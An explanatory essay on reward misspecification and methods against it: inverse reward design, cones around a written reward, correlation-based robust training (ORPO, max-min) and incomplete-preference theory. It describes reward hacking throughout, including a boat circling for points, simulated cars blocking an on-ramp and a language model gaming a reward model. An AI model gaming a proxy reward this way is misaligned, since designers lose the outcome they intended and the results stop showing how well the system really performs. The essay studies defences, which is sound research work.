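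In the two easier conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain. The first was the case described above, in which the training map could not reveal the weight of the lava indicator. The second simulated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but in the test map one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for the lava if it was nearer than the real target. The inverse-reward-design robot could infer that Alice's behaviour fitted a reward based on either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed. It largely avoided lava in both conditions.

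Real robots rarely have an indicator for the thing their designer forgot. In the harder conditions, each terrain type produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and no dimension indicated lava. Alice intended values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and $-0.2$ for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to the raw readings, using 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knew. The method did about as well in this version as in the easier conditions, because rewards that implicitly penalised lava's unusual readings were as probable as the one she had fitted.

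In the other version she first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached her values to its output. Every approach did considerably worse. The classifier had no label for lava and quite often labelled at least one lava cell as a target, which attracted the robot that took her reward literally. The inference also became harder. It had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the readings, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. This result matters more than the successes for anyone hoping to use the method on a modern system, since such systems commonly have learned components between the raw data and the reward.

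Touching lava is good evidence of a misleading reward only if the robot can navigate competently. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid run in which a language-model agent tried to go around the lava but miscounted the columns and moved up too early. The Lavaland measure would count that run as a failure of the reward.

### Why the average reward is not enough

Once the robot has a distribution over rewards, the obvious plan is to maximise expected reward. This throws the uncertainty away. How often a policy visits each situation and action doesn't depend on which reward is correct, so the expectation passes straight through the sum:

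$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]=J(\pi,\bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the possible rewards. A robot that learns nothing more about the reward as it goes along will therefore act exactly as if $\bar R$ were certain.

Suppose the direct route to the target crosses one cell of unfamiliar terrain, and a detour adds three steps, each with a reward of $-1$. Three equally probable reward functions assign the unfamiliar cell $-10$, 0 and $+10$. Their mean is 0, so a robot that plans with the mean takes the direct route. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for inferring a distribution over rewards from demonstrations, reports the same behavior in a small grid. With the mean reward, the learner's estimated value was 8.0 for crossing a tile of unknown reward and 5.2 for going round it, so it crossed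 the tile.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. They sample reward functions from the posterior, give them a common reference point, and choose the run whose lowest score across the sample is highest. In the example, the direct route could score $-10$ and the detour always scores $-3$, so the robot takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests two versions of worst-case planning, one that picks a single worst reward for the whole run and one that picks the worst reward separately at each step. The second is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst parts of different rewards. It was also much more reliable in the paper's tests, probably because the sample of rewards is finite. To avoid every dangerous kind of cell, the first version needs one sampled reward that penalizes them all heavily, while the second can use a different reward for each kind.

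Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of this caution. The robot avoids lava because it doesn't know whether lava is good or bad, and it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. The posterior alone cannot distinguish the two, so the researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### Narrowing the distribution

More than one written reward can help. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each of $N$ environments, instead of one that has to work in all of them. They treat each as a separate piece of evidence about a common true reward and multiply the probabilities:

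$$P(\theta^*=\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i).$$

They tested this independent reward design with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people who tuned a simulated robot arm to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took participants 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. The resulting behaviour also had 69.8 percent less regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) in new environments. The benefit was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem.

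Taking the product is justified only if the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. Someone who forgets about lava will probably forget it every time, so five rewards that all omit lava are not five independent pieces of evidence about it. The experiment also gave participants the intention. They saw the behaviour that a hidden reward produced and tried to reproduce it, so the method had a definite right answer to recover. Ratner and colleagues did this to keep differences in how people understood the task from affecting the comparison, but those differences are what make an accusation of gaming hard to settle.

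Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, have the system ask the designer questions. In their example, Alice is tuning a flight-booking assistant. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight, and she adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a \$7 nonstop flight. Her final reward shows only that this flight was the best on offer. It doesn't show how much she dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one. So the system asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a \$6 overnight flight and one that would pick an \$8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she wanted, but choosing the second reward function shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than \$2 to her.

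The system chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning one whose answer it can't predict now but could predict if it knew the true reward. Alice either picks from a short list of reward functions or sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. In simulations, asking small random questions outperformed ordinary inverse reward design in new environments after as few as five answers, and choosing the questions actively did better still. The simulated designer made errors of exactly the kind and frequency the method assumed, but real designers may not.

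In one simulation, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a reward that depended on combinations of features, while the method considered only linear rewards, which add features up. The posterior became narrow, but the system performed badly in new environments, so a narrow posterior alone does not show that the questions worked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence on the prior. They note that if Lavaland represented terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no linear reward would come close to what Alice wants.

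Questions about the training environment also cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there, so active inverse reward design doesn't solve the lava problem. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) repeats the questions as the system encounters new batches of environments, and has the system plan cautiously in the meantime. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for problems earlier, by proposing environments in which the current reward is likely to fail. Some of the most useful environments looked easy by ordinary measures but triggered bad behaviour in subtle ways. If a tool like this had shown the boat-race researchers a lagoon with three reappearing targets, they could have objected before training.

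### Ignorance about a single reward

Recent work seems to have adopted the general idea more than the observation model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a distribution over a language model's objectives and narrows it with further evidence, but that distribution is over what the model pursues, while Alice's is over what the designer meant. Marklund and colleagues' March 2026 paper on catastrophe also treats the true reward as a random variable, but it assumes that the written reward is independent of the environment given the true reward. That assumption fails when a designer tunes a reward by watching the system in the environment where it will run. Inverse reward design relies on knowing which environment shaped the designer's choice.

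In a second paper, from November, Marklund and colleagues use such a distribution to represent the beliefs of the designer or a third party. They argue that the uncertainty of the system's own algorithm is part of what is being evaluated, so it cannot also be the standard. The Lavaland robot shows why an evaluator needs a distribution that the system did not use to choose its behaviour. The robot plans by its own posterior, so it will tend to look good when judged by that posterior, even when the prior is wrong.

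In all these methods, the distribution represents uncertainty about one true reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls the goal "true, unobserved". In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as an assistance game, in which a person and a system share a goal that the person knows and the system has to learn.

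Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of a true one. This fits the case of Alice and the lava, because she never thought about lava but would recognise the right answer at once. It fits less well with the question of how many seconds a place in the boat race is worth, which may have no true answer. If the designer writes down ten seconds, the method treats that number as a fallible report of a true value and spreads probability over other values that would have led to similar racing. Asking the designer questions would then narrow the range, even if there was no true value to find.

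## Drawing a set around the written reward

Another way to fill the admissible set is to assume that the written reward is roughly right and admit every reward function close enough to it. This method needs neither demonstrations nor a record of the environment the designer had in mind, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness and what cutoff to use.

The simplest set includes every reward function whose values never differ from the written reward's by more than some constant. Laidlaw and colleagues find this unsuitable because, in many realistic cases of gaming, the written reward is wildly wrong in a few situations and reasonable elsewhere. Other researchers have used angles or correlations to compare reward functions instead.

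### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a reward function as a vector with one coordinate for each pair of situation and action. A policy's occupancy measure $\eta_\pi$ is a point in the same space, and its return is the dot product $\eta_\pi\cdot R$. (They don't scale the visits to add up to one.)

The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a polytope (a flat-sided shape) with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Any part of a reward vector perpendicular to this polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect a comparison between policies. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part by projection and write $MR$ for what remains. The projected angle between two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ is the angle between $MR_1$ and $MR_2$. It is zero exactly when the two rewards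 rank all policies alike, so potential shaping and positive scaling don't change it.

In the two-place boat example, a reward has four coordinates but the polytope has only two dimensions. Suppose the written reward gives 1 for a step of racing, 3 for a step of circling and nothing for crossing between the two places. Racing then earns 2 and circling earns 3. The projected angle between this reward and the course-only reward is about 87 degrees, so the two are almost unrelated.

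The admissible set is a cone containing every reward within an angle $\theta$ of the written one. Suppose policy $\pi_B$ earns more written reward than $\pi_A$. For angles up to 90 degrees, Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward in the cone ranks $\pi_A$ above $\pi_B$ exactly when

$$\frac{J(\pi_B,R_w)-J(\pi_A,R_w)}{\lVert \eta_{\pi_B}-\eta_{\pi_A}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_w\rVert.$$

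The left side is the gain in written reward per unit of change in behaviour. If a big change in behaviour brings only a small gain, the direction of change is nearly at right angles to the written reward, and tilting the reward slightly turns the gain into a loss. Circling beats racing by 1 in written reward, and their occupancy measures are $\sqrt 6$ apart. Any cone around the written reward wider than about 10 degrees therefore contains a reward that ranks racing higher. To include the course-only reward, the cone would have to widen to 87 degrees. It would then cover nearly half of all the directions in the plane, including many rewards that are implausible readings of the designer's intent.

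### Stopping early

The theorem also gives a rule for when to stop training. Karwowski and colleagues picture training as a path through the polytope that always moves in the direction that increases the written reward fastest. If the angle between the written and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the true reward. This is a geometric version of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. After later turns, the written reward rises less per unit of change, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

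The rule stops optimization at the first policy whose next step satisfies the inequality above. Until then, no reward in the cone has fallen. If the gain per unit of change shrinks steadily along the path, this stopping point also has the best worst case in the cone.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, grids with a cliff, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make written rewards at a range of angles to the true one. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as training pressure increased, but it never fell when they used the stopping rule.

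However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, and the loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule stops training as soon as a single reward in the cone would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. Its perfect record of preventing falls is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had made both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. Setting $\theta$ too large only stops training too soon, but setting it too small can make the result as bad as ordinary training.

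### Correlation on familiar behaviour

The projected angle counts every pair of situation and action equally, including pairs that nobody would normally encounter. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some typical behaviour instead and write a reward that works for it. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

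So Laidlaw and colleagues measure closeness only on the behaviour of a base policy $\pi_0$. The written reward has correlation $r$ with a reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\frac{R_w-J(\pi_0,R_w)}{\sigma_w}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r,$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's visits.

A policy that moves away from familiar behaviour can break the correlation. To measure how far it has moved, they use the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

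$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

This is zero when the policies behave identically and large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. Let $p$ be the new policy's advantage over the base policy in written reward, in standard deviations. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(p-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

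Laidlaw and colleagues write about one true reward, but the bound holds for every reward with correlation $r$, so it already covers a set of rewards. The bound leads to a training method called ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), which maximises $J(\pi,R_w)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_w\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The penalty for unfamiliar behaviour increases as the correlation weakens.

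Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a related penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's choice of actions and the old one's. In the diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Only a penalty on occupancy reflects this drift. The KL penalty also grows slowly as behaviour becomes more unusual, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially in the log ratio of the two visit frequencies. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent.

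Here is the true reward in four of their settings, as the median of five runs:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
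| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

In the pandemic setting, the system sets lockdown levels and the written reward omits their political downsides. In the glucose setting, the written reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in every setting. It also achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic setting. These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have no way to identify.

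In the language-model setting, a small reward model (a network trained to predict people's preferences) supplied the written reward, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the larger model because they found that it could also be gamed with enough optimisation, which makes it a written reward too, though a better one than the small model.

### The worst reward in the set

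*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward in the whole set of correlated rewards. It first shifts and stretches each reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits, which puts the rewards on a common scale without changing how each one ranks policies. The set then contains every reward whose correlation with the written reward is exactly $r$. The written reward isn't in the set unless $r=1$, because its correlation with itself is 1.

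Correlation is the cosine of an angle in a space where each situation-action pair is weighted by how often the base policy visits it. So this set is the surface of a cone, while Karwowski and colleagues use the solid cone. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.3 to about 73.

The geometry makes it easy to find the worst member. Every reward in the set has the form

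$$R = r\,R_w+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the written reward. Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$ be the ratio of the new policy's visits to the base policy's. The function $L-1$ records how behaviour has changed, and its squared length is $\chi^2$. Part of this change lies in the direction of the written reward and has length $p$. The rest, $L-1-pR_w$, has length $\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$. The worst $u$ points directly against the rest, so the worst reward is

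$$R^* = r\,R_w-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-pR_w}{\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}}.$$

It penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the base policy, except for changes the written reward accounts for. The training objective is the return under this reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

This objective penalises only departures from the base policy that don't follow the written reward, while ORPO penalises them all. Dividing by $r$ gives the penalty a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is the tangent of the cone's angle. Karwowski and colleagues found the same weight, $\tan\theta$, when they derived the best worst-case policy for their own cone.

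A small example shows what the set can look like. Suppose a boat can race, circle or drift, in any proportion, and the game gives 10, 20 and 0 points for these. The base policy is a beginner who races half the time, circles a quarter of the time and drifts the rest. With $r=0.6$, only two rewards are in the set:

| Reward function | Racing | Circling | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, rescaled | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
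| First member | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.65 |
| Second member | −0.80 | 1.65 | −0.05 |

In the worst case, a boat that maximises points circles all the time and scores 0.05, while a boat that always races scores $-0.80$. The max-min policy races half the time and circles the other half, and it scores 0.42 under both members of the set. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees only 0.24 for this policy because the bound isn't tight.

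But if the designer cared only about racing, the intended reward would be 1 for racing and 0 for everything else. That reward has no correlation with points here, so no set with a positive $r$ would include it. If the beginner instead raced 70 percent of the time and circled only 5 percent, the correlation would be about 0.6, and the set with $r=0.6$ would include it. So for the same designer and game, whether the intended reward belongs to the set depends on whose behaviour we use to measure the correlation.

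### Restricting the set to known features

If the set contains every correlated reward, the worst one may be absurd. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* therefore tries a linear version, which admits only weighted sums of known features, as inverse reward design does, and doesn't allow negative weights. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. An algorithm repeatedly searches for the worst weights that satisfy the correlation condition and updates the policy against them.

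People can read these weights, and the researchers suggest using them to find weak points in a written reward. The evidence for this is mixed. During training in the traffic setting, the worst-case weight on acceleration was the largest and the one on distance between vehicles fell almost to zero. In the final evaluation, distance had the largest weight and acceleration the smallest, so a designer would reach opposite conclusions about which feature to fix depending on which set of weights they used.

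### Results against ORPO and an ensemble

The Tulane researchers tested both versions in the settings Laidlaw and colleagues had used, including a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and the written reward gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. They also retrained ORPO with a better estimate of how far its behaviour had moved from the base policy's. For this estimate, ORPO relies on a network that learns to distinguish the states the new policy visits from those the base policy visits. In the original traffic runs, the network's error stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing would give. With more training, the error fell below 0.2. Some of ORPO's weaknesses may therefore come from its implementation rather than its objective.

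These are the average true rewards:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better estimate | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |
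| Reward-model ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 |

ORPO obtained the most true reward in the traffic, tomato and language model settings. In the pandemic setting it did worse than the base policy, while both max-min versions did better. We should expect a method that optimizes for the worst case to lose some true reward, since the experimenters' true reward is usually not the worst member of the set.

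The ensemble averaged the scores of five small reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. It improved only slightly on the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than max-min. The researchers conclude that ensembles alone are not enough to deal with gaming. That conclusion seems too general, because they tested one way of combining five models that all started from the same pretrained network. They also note that the two approaches can be combined, with an ensemble supplying the written reward for max-min training.

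The worst-case returns look much better for max-min. They are in standard deviations, and they leave out situations that the base policy never visited:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation $r$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| ORPO, better estimate | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | −1.09 | – |
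| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |
| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | – | – | – |

Max-min has the best worst case in every environment except tomato. But a reward that puts the worst case five million standard deviations below the mean isn't a plausible description of what anyone wants from lockdowns. Such extremes are possible because a reward can take enormous values in situations the base policy almost never visits and still keep the same correlation. Large differences in this table may reflect such rewards more than any risk a designer would recognise.

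The max-min policies in the table all score below zero on the objective they were trained to maximize. After rescaling, the base policy scores exactly zero under every reward in the set, so by this criterion they are all worse than the base policy. The objective's maximum is therefore at least zero, and training didn't get close to it. The policies did improve true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee those gains.

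The linear version's worst-case scores were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, when the researchers considered only rewards built from the features in the written reward. The scores fell to $-0.12$ and $-0.17$ when they instead used the true reward's features, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer listing the right features, and a designer who could do that would have avoided much of the problem.

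The researchers also held the trained policies fixed and scored them on 1,000 sampled sets of feature weights at each level of correlation. In the traffic and pandemic environments, max-min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. This is better evidence of robustness than the results on the extreme worst cases, because it covers many rewards made from features that people might care about.

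### Choosing the angle or the correlation

Each of these methods needs a number that can't be derived from the written reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The Tulane researchers say there is currently no principled way to choose $r$. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and aimed to keep the one whose policy had the best worst-case return.

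This criterion is awkward because changing $r$ also changes the set that defines the worst case. For policies that do well on the written reward, as theirs did, a higher $r$ makes the worst member milder, so the same policy looks safer. The criterion also doesn't fully explain their choices of $r$. In the tomato environment, $r=0.2$ gave a better worst-case return than the 0.4 they used ($-0.72$ against $-1.37$), although the policy trained at 0.4 spent far less time in situations the base policy had never visited.

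The choice matters a great deal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports the true reward for all nine values in four settings, which makes it possible to count how many produced a better policy than the base policy:

| Setting | Value used | Values that beat the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
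| Tomato | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Only 13 of the 36 combinations improved on the base policy. The other 23 ended with less true reward, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking. No single value of $r$ worked in all four settings. The researchers advise starting with a moderate $r$, around 0.3 to 0.4, but this would have failed in the pandemic and glucose settings. The failures at low values are odd because a low $r$ heavily penalizes leaving the base policy, which should keep the new policy close to it. The training algorithm probably didn't solve the optimization problem well.

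The researchers propose two better ways to handle $r$, but haven't tested either. The first is to obtain the true reward for a sample of situations and actions, calculate its correlation with the written reward, and use the lower end of a confidence interval. The second is to look for a policy that is never far from the best available one, whatever $r$ is. The first could work when intent is unknown, because the designer can be asked to score a few cases. When intent is indeterminate, different acceptable readings may have different correlations with the written reward, so there is no single value to estimate. Choosing $r$ then means deciding how far an acceptable reading can depart from what the designer wrote.

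### Places the base policy never visits

The correlation condition lets a reward function in the set give any value to situations and actions that the base policy never visits. The guarantees of both correlation methods therefore cover only policies that stay within the situations and actions the base policy visits.

This can be a useful form of caution in training. If one visit to an unfamiliar place might be arbitrarily bad, the max-min policy should avoid it. But the algorithm first has to detect such places, which it does by checking whether the network that compares the two policies gives an infinite ratio. It found no unvisited places in the pandemic and glucose settings, but the researchers suspect that the network may have missed rare events.

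The tomato grid is small enough to count visits directly. The researchers assign every unvisited combination of situation and action the same minimum reward, $R_{\min}$, and add it to the worst case in proportion to the time spent there. Max-min spends about 0.001 percent of its time in these combinations, compared with 0.003 percent for the better-trained ORPO, which the researchers take as a sign that max-min is more robust. But ORPO has a better worst case elsewhere, so max-min overtakes it only if $R_{\min}$ is below about $-13,500$ standard deviations. Whether anything in a tomato garden could be that bad depends on the designer's values and can't be determined from the correlation.

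Someone who always finishes the boat race never enters the lagoon, so using that person as the base policy leaves the value of circling as unconstrained as using the designer's own racing did. The set can justify steering a new boat away from the lagoon, but not judging a boat that is already circling. Adding some circling to the base policy would limit the lagoon's possible values. But as the beginner's example shows, it can also lower the correlation between points and racing until the set no longer includes the reward the designer intended.

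## Sets for designers whose preferences are incomplete or conflicting

The methods described so far try to build a set that contains the reward the designer intended. But a designer who never decided how many seconds a place in the boat race is worth may not have intended any single reward. A set can still describe what such a designer wants, as long as nobody treats its members as guesses at a hidden true reward. Economists have developed most of the theory for this case, which they call incomplete preferences.

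### Neither better, worse nor equal

A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they prefer neither and are not indifferent between them. Indifference means that the two options are exactly as good as each other, so any improvement to one, however small, should make the person prefer it. We can therefore test for incompleteness by slightly improving one option and checking whether the person still prefers neither.

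Suppose the designer can't rank a boat that finishes first in 100 seconds against one that finishes third in 90. If they were indifferent between the two, they would prefer a win in 99 seconds to the third place, because a win in 99 seconds is clearly better than a win in 100. If they still can't rank the faster win against the third place, they were not indifferent. But this test can't fully separate incomplete preferences from unknown ones. A designer who has a definite trade-off between time and place, but knows it only vaguely, might give the same answers.

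The philosopher Ruth Chang argues from cases like this that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, the options are still comparable. The sets below don't distinguish parity from incomparability, because they record only that none of the three usual relations holds.

Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that people can have incomplete preferences about a trade-off without being irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. No single reward function can represent that, because it assigns each option a number, and for any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. The paper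 suggests several replacements, including rewards with more than one component and utilities that are intervals.

### Many functions for one preference

Let $k$ be the number of seconds a place is worth, and score each finish by

$$u_k = -\text{time} - k\times\text{position}.$$

Suppose the designer is sure that a place is worth at least 3 seconds and at most 12, but has no view about the values between. Two functions are enough to describe these preferences:

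| Finish | Score at $k=3$ | Score at $k=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| First in 100 seconds | −103 | −112 |
| First in 99 seconds | −102 | −111 |
| First in 95 seconds | −98 | −107 |
| Third in 90 seconds | −99 | −126 |

The 99-second win scores higher than the 100-second win in both columns, so the designer prefers it. But it scores higher than the third place in one column and lower in the other, so the designer has no preference between those two. A 95-second win scores higher than the third place in both columns, so the designer prefers the win.

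Economists call this a multi-utility representation. A set $U$ of utility functions represents a person's preferences if, for all options $x$ and $y$,

$$x \succeq y \iff u(x)\ge u(y)\ \text{ for every } u\in U,$$

where $x \succeq y$ means that the person considers $x$ at least as good as $y$. Intervals would lose some of this information. The 99-second win scores between −111 and −102, and the 100-second win between −112 and −103. These intervals overlap, so a rule that required one interval to lie wholly above the other couldn't rank even these two finishes. The set can, because it compares them at the same price for a place.

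When chance is involved, each function should value a lottery at its expected score. A set of such functions can represent a preference only if the preference meets four conditions. Every lottery must be at least as good as itself. If $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ must be at least as good as $r$. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes how they rank. Continuity requires that if every lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. Classical expected utility theory adds completeness, which reduces the set to essentially one function.

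Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary when the outcomes form a compact metric space, which includes any finite list of outcomes. They left open whether the same is true for an arbitrary set of outcomes when each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that it is true if the set is countable and can fail if the set is uncountable.

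McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, drop the restriction to lotteries and consider any collection whose members can be mixed in fixed proportions. They use a weaker form of continuity, which says that if every mixture of $x$ and $y$ is better than $z$, however little $x$ it contains, then $y$ must be at least as good as $z$. Together with independence, this guarantees a representation when the collection has countably many dimensions, but not always when it has more. In larger collections, adding a condition they call countable domination is enough. This condition requires a countable list of comparisons such that the difference in value in any other comparison is at most a finite multiple of the difference in some comparison on the list.

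Their theorem applies directly to reward functions. If a system has finitely many situations and actions, the occupancy measures of its policies form a convex set of finite dimension, so policies can be mixed in the required sense. A function that respects mixing on this set is a weighted sum of visits, and that is the return under some reward function. So if a designer's preferences over policies depend only on occupancy and satisfy the conditions, there is a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions such that

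$$\pi\succeq\pi_0 \iff J(\pi,R)\ge J(\pi_0,R)\ \text{ for every } R\in\mathcal R.$$

This is the best available justification for using a set when intent is indeterminate, because the set describes the designer's preferences exactly and there is nothing further to find. But the conditions are demanding. A designer who wants the boat to be consistent from race to race cares about more than average visits. No ordinary reward function can express that, so a set of them can't either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar point about the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what happened earlier.

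### How far the preferences determine the set

Different sets can represent the same preferences. Leonetti explains that two sets do so exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once we add all constant functions to each. So the preferences stay the same if we multiply a member by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include a weighted average of existing members in the set. McCarthy and colleagues prove a more abstract version of this result.

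*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) proposes using the largest possible set, the cone of all utility functions compatible with a person's rankings. With finitely many options, these functions all agree on exactly the person's original rankings. Using the largest set avoids an arbitrary choice between equivalent sets and doesn't require anyone to rank lotteries.

The lack of uniqueness doesn't affect the preferences a set represents, but it makes a majority vote among the set's functions arbitrary. In the boat race, suppose one function values a place at 3 seconds and another values it at 12. Adding a third function that values a place at 4 seconds, or at 11, leaves the represented preferences unchanged. The 100-second win beats the 90-second third place only when a place is worth more than 5 seconds. Adding the 4-second function therefore creates a majority for third place, while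 adding the 11-second function creates a majority for the win. The designer's preferences are the same in both cases, so the majority is not evidence of what the designer prefers.

The unanimity rule also needs a small change. Adding a constant reward to a set doesn't change the preferences the set represents but, as before, makes the rule clear every suspect. In this theory, a designer strictly prefers the baseline if the suspect does no better under any member of the set and worse under at least one. A rule that uses this condition gives the same result for every set that represents the same preferences.

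### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Experimenters have trouble detecting incomplete preferences because people can usually pick something even when they have no preference. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, addressed this by giving participants 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. Over the 21 choices, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second always had the same unknown mixture. Participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent and leave the choice to a fair random device.

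Someone who treats the unknown urn as having one definite chance of winning should be indifferent at most once, when the known urn offers the same chance. About half the participants chose the middle option repeatedly. Hardly anyone did so in a second experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

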